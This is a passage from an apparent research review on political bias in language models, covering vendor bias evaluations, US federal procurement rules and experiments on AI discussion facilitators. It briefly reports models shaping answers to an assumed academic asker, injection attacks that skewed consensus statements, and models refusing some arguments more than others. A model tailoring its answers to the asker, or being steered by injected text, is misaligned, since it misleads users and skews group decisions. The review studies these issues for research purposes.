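|---|---|
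| (nothing) | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of that |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. On a smaller set of questions, the models also answered 75% of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt their answers to someone they assume is an academic.

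This is a serious objection to treating the lean as a fixed opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the models' own reports about the asker are weak evidence, but the effect of the conservative introduction is too large to dismiss. Some of the difference between the effects of the two political introductions was unavoidable, because a model that starts at 77% can rise by only 23 points but fall by 77.

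Despite this result, the default lean could still be harmful, because someone who doesn't mention their politics could get left-leaning answers, whatever the reason for them. Törnberg and Schimmel call the baseline lean real. Their experiment shows that a single test can't predict how a model will answer a conservative, let alone a group in which several people disagree.

### American categories elsewhere

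A position that is left-wing in the US may be ordinary elsewhere. The Post's test classified GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare as left-leaning, but conservatives in many countries accept a public health system. A model with a worldwide audience might look left-wing to Americans just because it is close to the middle of world opinion.

That may explain part of the lean in American tests, but it can't explain why models also lean left on the German and Swiss questionnaires, which compare them with local parties.

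A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Barmettler asked the models to vote on the Swiss referendums in all four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. Exler and colleagues found a smaller effect, with an average lean of 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English.

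Refusals can also bias the results. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. This can disadvantage either political side, depending on how the positions are worded. An operator who tests only whether a model will support each side's proposals would miss this difference.

### When the evidence favours one side

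On some questions, a balanced answer would be worse. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. For example, there is good evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, so a model that argues against them may be following economists rather than Democrats. *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.5 million prompts for testing bias in writing tasks, also accepts that a consistent stance is desirable on some issues.

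Gemini's results show the problem with rewarding balance on every question. It was the only model to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory, which was that conquest could strengthen the US economy. In 2024, an earlier version of Gemini would not say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, an error that Google quickly fixed.

Still, this objection applies to only some of the questions. People who agree on every fact can disagree about whether to keep the death penalty, because the answer depends largely on values. Hall and his colleagues mostly chose questions of this kind, and even Democrats perceived a slant. In the replication, GPT-5.5 also kept its mild lean after the author removed the fringe questions. A fairer test would score factual and moral questions separately and require balance only on the moral ones.

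### Where the lean could come from

The most obvious possible cause of the political lean is the training text. *MillStone* (2025) summarises research in which models trained on politically slanted text produced slanted output. This shows that training text can cause a lean, but not that it caused the one seen in chatbots' policy answers.

The leftward lean may also come from later training, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer. Faulborn and colleagues found that models generally move left at this stage, and *MillStone* reports the same result from Rozado, who found untuned models fairly unbiased.

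Comparisons of untuned and tuned models can't cleanly show whether tuning creates a political lean. An untuned model often ignores a questionnaire's format or answers almost at random, and random answers average out near the centre. The lean might already exist and only become visible once the model can answer properly. Khetan and Khetan found almost no difference between what they call the base and tuned versions of the model Qwen (25.7 and 26.1), but their base version could follow detailed role-play instructions, so it had probably had some tuning already.

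If later training causes the lean, the raters' politics may not be the reason. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* cites an experiment in which rewarding truthfulness alone produced a modest left lean. Its author also suggests that developers train models hard to avoid bigotry, and that online bigotry often appears next to ordinary conservative opinions, so the models learn to avoid both. This is plausible, but the post doesn't test it. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and attributes the lean to the aims of this training. Gemini's results make it hard to believe that a strong lean is inevitable, since Google also trains its models to be helpful and harmless.

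Company instructions are easier to rule out as the main cause. The Post still found the lean when it reached the models through their programming interfaces and supplied its own instructions, so the hidden prompts of the consumer apps presumably played no part. Instructions can change a model's answers, as the neutrality prompt did, and companies can also train a particular position into a model. The Decoder suspects that xAI did one or the other on trans rights, where Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public view, but one answer isn't much evidence.

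Barmettler found no significant difference between Chinese and Western models on the Swiss questionnaire, and takes this as evidence that training text isn't the cause of the lean. But the questions were in German, and Chinese and American developers probably collect much the same German text from the web. Developers may also train on the output of each other's models, which The Decoder suggests as a reason for Grok's left-leaning answers. In that case, a lean that began in one company's training could reach the others through their training text.

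Macmillan-Scott and colleagues describe how researchers could separate these causes for the shifts they measured, and the same design would work for the lean itself. Researchers would need to give the same questions to successive versions of one model, saved at each stage of its training. For most leading models, only the developers have those versions.

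## Attempts to make models politically even-handed

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a definition of political bias and built an automated test around it. The US government made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. These efforts define bias so differently that a model can do well under one definition and badly under another.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

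OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five behaviours that make an answer biased:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- stressing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

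The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The charged conservative prompt on immigration begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", while the charged liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization". A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

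These scores do not measure the direction of bias. A model whose biased answers are split evenly between left and right gets the same score as one whose biased answers all favour the left.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include ones about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in 100 is about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 is, it would be 10%. The estimate is reassuring about ChatGPT as a whole, but it doesn't help much in judging a facilitator used only for political discussions.

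### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model gives both sides of a political issue the same quality of help. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair make the same request from opposing sides. The pairs cover 150 US political topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers with three options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The criteria depended on the task, such as evidence and persuasiveness for arguments, or creativity and execution for stories. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

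| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic wrote that prompt for its own app, and operators who use Claude through the API write their own instructions, so Claude's scores of 94% and 95% may not apply to a facilitator built that way.

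The choice of grader made some difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs, but two graders that each rated a random 90% of pairs as even-handed would agree 82% of the time, so their agreement corrected for chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude marked it as uneven, so Llama's low score partly reflects Claude's stricter grading.

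Anthropic also reports how often the answers acknowledged opposing views, from 31% for Llama 4 to 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 among the models it gives figures for. A higher rate isn't obviously better. An answer counted if the grader rated it 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means it hedges so much that its position is hard to find. Someone who asks for the best case against a policy probably doesn't want that much hedging, and under Anthropic's own guidelines, Claude should provide the best case for most viewpoints on request.

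### What a paired test catches and misses

The table shows how the test would probably treat four models given an invented pair of prompts, "Argue that the government should raise the minimum wage" and "Argue that the government should not raise the minimum wage".

| What the model does (illustrative) | Likely verdict | Does the test catch the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes three paragraphs with evidence for the rise, but four vague bullet points against it | First answer is better | Yes |
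| Declines both requests | Similarly helpful | Only in the separate count of refusals |
| Writes two equally good essays, but recommends the rise whenever someone asks a neutral question | Similarly helpful | No |
| Asked if it would support a rise, says yes; asked if it would support a freeze, says no; gives good reasons both times | Similarly helpful | No |

The last row is the most awkward for Anthropic, because "would you support" questions are one of the test's task types. The grader compares how helpful the two answers are, so it could easily pass them even though both take the same side.

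The 50% threshold can also hide a small, constant lean. For example, on every pair the grader could give a probability of 60% to "similarly helpful", 35% to "the left-wing answer is better" and 5% to "the right-wing answer is better". The model would score 100%, even though the grader rated a left-wing advantage seven times as likely as a right-wing one. GPT-5 failed on about 150 of the 1,350 pairs, but the published percentages don't show which side got the better answers, so nobody can tell from them whether it leaned left, leaned right or was inconsistent.

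The test can also penalise a model for answering honestly. Some prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If most of the research supports one side, an accurate model will write a stronger answer for that side, and the difference between the paired answers will count against it.

The test is still useful for what it measures. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so an operator can run it on their own system and record which side the system favors in each uneven pair.

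### Why outside tests find more bias

The Washington Post found only left-leaning arguments in 80% of GPT-5.5's answers, while OpenAI had found hardly any bias in GPT-5. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but the tests also differ in almost every other respect.

| Test | What it asks | What counts as bias | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open-ended questions with five degrees of slant | Any of five behaviours | GPT-5 |
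| Anthropic | Requests from opposing sides | Better help for one side | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Washington Post | 30 policy questions, answered in at most 30 words | Arguments from only one side | A reporter |
| Hall and his colleagues | Questions on 30 political topics | Slant that readers perceive | 10,007 Americans |

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* replicated the Post's test and showed that answer length alone has a large effect.

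How answers are scored matters as much. GPT-5.5 was mostly balanced by the Post's measure, giving arguments from both sides in 81.1% of its answers to questions that divide the two parties. But when judge models rated the overall leaning of those same answers, they placed 67.4% at least somewhat left of centre. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

The companies' tests may also overstate how even-handed their own models are, because a grader can miss a political lean it shares. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them, and Anthropic trains Claude on traits such as not revealing whether it is liberal or conservative. Training a model towards a definition of neutrality should improve its score on a test of that definition, but the improvement may not extend to questions the test leaves out.

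Of the four companies whose models appear in both Anthropic's test and the Post's (Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI), OpenAI had the least even-handed model each time. The results differ much more on how large the bias is than on which company's model is the most biased.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

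The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It prohibits developers only from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output, and it allows those judgments if the user asked for them or can readily see them. A lean that a model picked up accidentally from its training text might not break that rule, although it could still conflict with the demand for neutral tools. Companies can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing things like the system prompt and test results. A company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

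OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, explains how companies show that they comply. At a minimum, they must provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report biased output. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test but sets no passing score. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

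In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that companies in effect assess themselves, and that agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's main example is Grok. A coalition including Hickok's organisation warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about "white genocide", but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok also complains that reports of biased output go to the company and not to the government. This complaint is only partly fair, because OMB also requires agencies to give their staff a way to report violations.

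In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s new draft AI procurement clause could mean* (2026) reports that the March draft of the clause named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not be programmed to favour. That draft also required companies to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June draft removed this qualifier and required companies to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*.

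The final version is much softer. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Companies must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, which keeps most of the truth-seeking principle. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias.

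The government can still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend the model at any time. The financial threat is weaker, because the clause caps what a company pays for removing its model at 25% of the order's value. Hickok reports that xAI charges each agency 42 cents for 18 months of Grok, which would put the cap at about 10 cents per agency. A company with such a contract would worry more about losing the government as a customer.

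The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies where a language model handles government data and is a material part of what the government buys, and formal rulemaking will follow. An agency buying a model under such a contract to summarise public comments would probably have to use the clause.

### Whose neutrality?

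People seem to want neutral answers, judging by the perceived-slant study. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Hall suggests that companies could measure the slant users perceive and adjust their models accordingly, and that policymakers could use the same measurements to evaluate bias.

This would at least take the decision away from companies' own graders. But if many readers wrongly see an accurate summary of the research on tariffs as slanted, adjusting the model to please them would make it less accurate.

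Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible because the political spectrum has no neutral point. A moderate opinion is also a political position, and an answer that seems neutral to one person can seem biased to another.

Presenting both sides doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to choose the sides. In the high street example, even a careful summary of the cases for and against closure would leave out people who want to close the street only at weekends. Somebody also has to decide which questions have more than one side. OpenAI's definition calls for balance where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic's calls for it where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Both definitions leave this judgment, the hardest political one, to whoever applies them.

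Models can differ in how biased they are, even though none can be perfectly neutral. A model that writes a careful essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other treats them unequally, wherever one thinks the political centre is. Equal treatment of this kind is a narrower goal than neutrality, but it can at least be tested.

A new administration can reverse the standard its predecessor set. Brookings contrasts Trump's order with President Biden's, which warned that irresponsible use of AI had intensified existing inequities and caused new kinds of discrimination. Trump's order treats attempts to correct such problems as a source of bias, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a reprint of the Post's article, reports that the order made Democrats fear that AI would start tilting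 right. The replication's author worries that exaggerated findings of left-wing bias could help Trump pressure companies into skewing their models in his favour.

The softer GSA clause makes this less likely than the order's title suggests. But a company that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to avoid anything officials might call ideological, and it has to guess what that includes because there is no published pass mark.

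### Writing neutrality into a facilitator's instructions

An operator can avoid some of these disputes by having the model ask questions instead of describing the sides. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before a group discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, each member spent seven minutes talking privately to a chatbot, answering written reflection questions alone, or watching an unrelated video.

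The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions were to act as a strictly neutral partner and help people put their views into words, separate what they know from what they assume, and explore how an opponent might reason. It had to avoid making people feel attacked or pressured to change their minds. The instructions limited replies to two or three sentences and discouraged filler and repetitive questions. If someone asked for a fact, the chatbot had to tell them to look it up.

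These rules cover several of the behaviours on OpenAI's list. A chatbot that gives no opinions or facts has few chances to favour a side openly, and the participants supply the opposing arguments themselves. It can still favour a side through its questions, for instance by asking supporters of a policy to examine their assumptions more often than it asks opponents.

The groups that had talked to the chatbot then had better discussions, as measured by an index of how well people justify their claims, respect counterarguments and work towards agreement. On average, they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups given the written questions and 0.31 higher than groups that watched the video, which puts the average chatbot group above about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy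 for those who disagreed with them.

Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to groups that had picked up its style. This is less of a worry because Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found them reliable. A bigger limitation is that every chatbot had the neutrality instructions. The experiment shows that a chatbot with these instructions can improve a discussion, but not that the instructions caused the improvement or that the chatbot was neutral.

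The timing of opinion changes is a reason to check whether the chatbot leaned to one side. People who used the chatbot changed their minds after the private reflection, whereas people in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. The chatbot may simply have helped people think, but a chatbot that leaned to one side would influence people in private, before others in the group could object.

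Neutrality rules also can't cover everything a facilitator does during a discussion. The facilitators in the charity experiment had instructions not to introduce their own ideas, but they still seemed to shift where the money went. An operator could write more specific rules, such as requiring the facilitator to ask every side for reasons.

An operator could check such rules with Anthropic's paired method. The operator takes a transcript in which three people support a policy and two oppose it, makes a copy with the positions swapped, and gives both to the facilitator. If the facilitator asks the supporters to justify themselves in the original, it should ask the same of the opponents, who are now the majority, in the copy. The difficult part is rewriting the arguments so that each side's case is equally strong in both versions.

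## Whether a model's leaning carries over into the discussions it runs

The only way to find out whether a model favours one side when it runs a discussion is to have it run discussions and check which side benefits. Its answers to policy questions aren't enough to predict this. A model that supports a higher minimum wage when asked could still summarise the opponents' case fairly, while one that gives both sides when asked for its view might still keep leaving conservative arguments out of its summaries.

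Most chatbots give progressive answers, but studies of models running discussions don't consistently show the same leaning. Giving a moderator a political persona changed whose abuse it flagged, injection attacks that favoured right-wing parties changed more consensus statements, and the facilitators in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment moved money in no clear political direction. None of these results shows whether a model without political instructions represents the left and the right equally well.

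### Simulated Swiss lawmakers

Another chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis comes closer to this question. It tests whether a language model can write a statement that represents the different views within a party better than the party's own press release does.

The study covers 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. GPT-4o mini turned each lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023 into a structured record of the policies they had supported or opposed. An LLM agent with access to that record then wrote the lawmaker's position on each of 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The software gave the agent the lawmaker's real vote, so the agent could get the lawmaker's reasons wrong but not which side they took.

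The agents of each party then went through five rounds similar to those of the Habermas Machine. In each round, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote four candidate statements of up to 200 tokens. Every agent commented on what each candidate got right, left out or distorted. The best-rated candidate and the comments on it went into the next round.

Coverage here is the share of a party's internal factions that a statement represents. Gudiño-Rosero calculated it in three steps:

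1. Software sorted the lawmakers into factions by how they had voted, using a method adapted from Polis.
2. Each agent wrote a one-sentence verdict on how well the statement represented its lawmaker. Software converted the verdict to a score from 1 to 5 by comparing it with five reference sentences, from strong disagreement to strong agreement.
3. A faction counted as covered if its average score was at least 3.75.

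Suppose a party has factions of 12, 5 and 3 lawmakers. The factions give the joint statement average scores of 4.2, 3.9 and 3.1, so it covers two of the three. They give the press release 4.4, 3.2 and 3.0, so it covers one. The joint statement's coverage is therefore higher by one faction in three, or 33 percentage points. Each faction counts equally, so a statement can't score well by pleasing only the majority.

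The table shows how often the joint statement had a statistically clear gain over the press release after five rounds. The scores in the second column come from the lawmakers' records, and those in the third come from the same lawmakers' speeches about the projects.

| Party | Clear gains, scored from records | Clear gains, scored from speeches | Correlation between the two ways of scoring press releases |
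|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Die Mitte (centre) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP (centre-right) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |

Gains were common for most parties. This isn't surprising, because the model revised its statements using comments from the same agents that scored them, whereas a party writes a press release to persuade voters and look united.

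The differences between parties matter more here, but they are less clear than they look. The Social Democrats gained on 10 of 12 projects and the Swiss People's Party on 7 of 11. If both parties were equally likely to gain on a project, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. The FDP also doesn't fit a simple left-right pattern, since it did as well as any party when the scores came from records but much worse when they came from speeches.

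A smaller gain also needn't mean a worse statement. If the Swiss People's Party is more united than the others, its press releases may already cover most of its factions, leaving the model less to add.

### Why the conservative parties may have gained less

The correlations in the table are a check on the agents' accuracy. Gudiño-Rosero had a model score each press release twice from each lawmaker's point of view, once using the record up to 2023 and once using what the lawmaker later said about that project. The two sets of scores correlated fairly well for the Social Democrats (0.68) and poorly for the Swiss People's Party (0.22). This suggests that the agents represented left-wing lawmakers more accurately, but both sets of scores came from a model rather than from the lawmakers themselves.

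A correlation can also be low because the scores vary little. If nearly all of a party's lawmakers agree with its press releases, the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise, even if every agent is accurate.

Gudiño-Rosero suggests two explanations for the weaker match and also says that a third can't be ruled out:

- Conservatives may hold a wider range of positions than people on the left, so their records contain more mixed evidence.
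- Politicians on the right may more often describe or judge how things are, while those on the left more often say what should be done. A demand is easier to classify as support or opposition.
- The models' training text may represent the two sides unequally.

Only the third would be a political bias in the models themselves. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) gives some reason to take it seriously. The study separated three biases in conversations between LLMs, one of which was a pull towards the model's own default stance. If the same pull affects simulated lawmakers, progressive models would distort conservative lawmakers more.

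The design can't distinguish between these explanations because all three predict a weaker match for conservative parties. GPT-4o mini also built the records, wrote the positions and gave the verdicts, so bias could have entered at any of these steps. The scores based on speeches don't solve this, because a model still had to interpret the speeches.

A weak match doesn't explain the gains either. Die Mitte's correlation was almost as low as the Swiss People's Party's, but its joint statements beat the press releases on nine of ten projects.

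Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could repeat the study with models that lean differently, or rewrite speeches from the right as explicit demands and see whether the match improves. The best test would be to ask the lawmakers to rate the statements.

Even then, the study would cover only part of the problem, because each deliberation involved a single party and the model never had to weigh left against right in the same text.

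### Summaries of debates between left and right

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. They used each summary to reconstruct what each speaker had said and compared the result with the original speech. Ordinary measures of summary quality can miss it when a summary turns a speaker's opposition into support, because the summary still uses mostly the right words.

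The models favoured left-of-centre parties, mainly by including them in summaries more often and, to a much lesser extent, by misrepresenting them less. This is the most direct evidence that models can favour the left in a task similar to facilitation, since nobody gave them a political persona or asked for their opinions.

The models also tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate, and they represented people who spoke languages other than English less faithfully. Parties differ in when they speak and in which languages, so either problem could produce a gap between parties even without political bias.

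Cunningham and colleagues told the models to give all speakers equal attention, but this didn't help. Having a model summarise each speech separately before combining the summaries greatly reduced the bias against speeches in the middle of the debate. The gap between parties remained, so speaking order probably isn't its main cause.

Neglect of minority views, such as that reported in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, could also look like political bias. A model that leaves out small groups, whatever their politics, would omit conservatives more often in a mostly progressive consultation and seem to lean right in a mostly conservative town.

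### How far a slanted chatbot can move people

An unfair summary does more harm if it changes what people think. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, led from the University of Washington, in which 299 Democrats and Republicans each talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while the third had no political instructions.

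In one task, participants acted as mayor and divided money between four services. They then discussed their plan with the chatbot and could revise it.

| Change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (could be chance) |

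People therefore moved towards the chatbot's position even when it argued against their own party's usual priorities. Noticing the bias didn't reduce its effect. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but the correlation was weak.

These results show how a deliberately biased chatbot can affect one person. The version without political instructions is more relevant to ordinary facilitators. In a task where participants learned about obscure topics, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on the topics liberals usually support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act. The deliberately liberal version did not move them any further left.

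The same version had refused to take a side on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass Test. So people who use a model that looks neutral on a questionnaire can still shift leftward. Bias may not have caused that shift, however. Fisher and colleagues had no group that learned about the topics without a chatbot, and people may like a wildlife law more once they know what it does.

A newer experiment, reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), compared people who read about historical events on Wikipedia with people who read summaries by GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 (very conservative) to 5 (very liberal), opinions averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, and 3.67 after summaries it was asked to give a liberal slant. Relative to Wikipedia, the default summaries had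 about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

A shift of 0.1 on a five-point scale is small, and Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral baseline. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

Models can also push people further in the direction they already lean. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares millions of Reddit comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while users near the centre moved slightly left. Comments that were probably written with an LLM tended to echo the post they answered.

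Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments involved an LLM. But if a facilitator echoes people in the same way, it will mostly strengthen whichever side talks more, so the side it favors will vary from group to group.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful, since people are supposed to learn from a discussion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging whether a model's influence is acceptable by comparing it with deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its views again. The model's influence is easier to defend if people who talk to it change their minds in the way these citizens do. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which political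 direction is correct.

The researchers tested this with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Average opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, but not in a control group that talked to the models about travel.

The six models had similar effects on people, even though tests of policy answers often find large differences between models. This is another reason to doubt that a model's answers predict its influence on people. The polls brought the average views of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a 0–10 scale, but the chatbots didn't reduce the gap.

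A model can match the polls' pattern and still lean politically. Suppose a deliberative poll shifts opinion on three proposals by 6, 0 and −6 points, where positive numbers mean a move to the left. If discussions run by a model shift opinion by 8, 2 and −4 points, the correlation is perfect, but the model has moved people two points further left than the poll did on each proposal. A fair test needs to report this average difference as well as the correlation.

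Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard also has limits. Somebody has to choose the polls' reading material, old polls go out of date, and a well-informed model might sometimes influence people for the better in a way a poll didn't. Half of the experiment's 12 topics were about chatbots themselves. Every conversation was with one person, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would affect a group.

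### Which way the Habermas Machine moved people

The best evidence on groups comes from Tessler and colleagues' work on the Habermas Machine. In the main experiments, members' positions converged after mediation, but not when people just read and rated one another's opinions. Groups converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so mediation in general may cause the convergence.

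The researchers tested whether groups all moved in the same direction by holding a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
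| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Four of these shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, and the one on national pride was towards the right. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though this could be chance. With so few questions, it's hard to say much about the overall direction.

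Tessler and colleagues then tested whether the machine had caused the shifts. For each group, they measured how many of the machine's statements were on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion. If slanted statements had moved people, groups that saw more of them should have shifted further towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (coefficient 0.11, p = 0.152).

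The paper's summary says that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.25. The measure also captures only which side a statement takes, so it would miss a statement that sits in the middle but makes one side's reasons sound better.

The assembly also had no groups that discussed these nine questions without the machine, so people might have moved the same way after talking to each other, or after thinking about prisons for 15 minutes. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues recommend developing such tests further and using them to monitor deployed mediators. They point out that unfairness could enter when the machine writes the candidate statements, when it predicts how each person would rank them, or when it combines the rankings.

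### An experiment that would answer the question

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an LLM facilitator without political instructions moves a human group to the left or the right. The existing studies used simulated lawmakers, individual users, nonpolitical tasks or groups without a suitable comparison. A direct test would be fairly simple to design, but it would have to be large.

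Each group would have five people who disagree about a set of policies. Half of the groups would have three members on the left and two on the right, and half the reverse. This would distinguish a facilitator's political lean from a habit of siding with the majority. A facilitator that leans left would move both kinds of group left, whereas one that sides with the majority would move each group toward its own majority.

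**Conditions.** Researchers would randomly assign each group to one of three facilitators:

- A model that gave strongly left-leaning answers on policy questions.
- A model that gave balanced answers to the same questions.
- A fixed set of messages, written in advance, asking people to share their reasons and hear from everyone.

The two models would get identical instructions with no political content. A third condition would use a fixed script, to show how much of any shift comes from merely having a structured discussion. Alsobay and colleagues included a similar comparison, a one-time message. Córdova and colleagues found that a facilitator that messaged members privately improved decisions as much as one that addressed the whole group, but public messages would be better for a first political test because everyone would see the same thing. A fourth condition with trained human facilitators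 would be expensive but would show whether people do better.

Before and after the discussion, each member would privately rate their agreement with about ten proposals from 0 to 100. Half the proposals should be left-wing and half right-wing, so that a general tendency to agree doesn't look political. The main result would be how far each group moved left or right on average.

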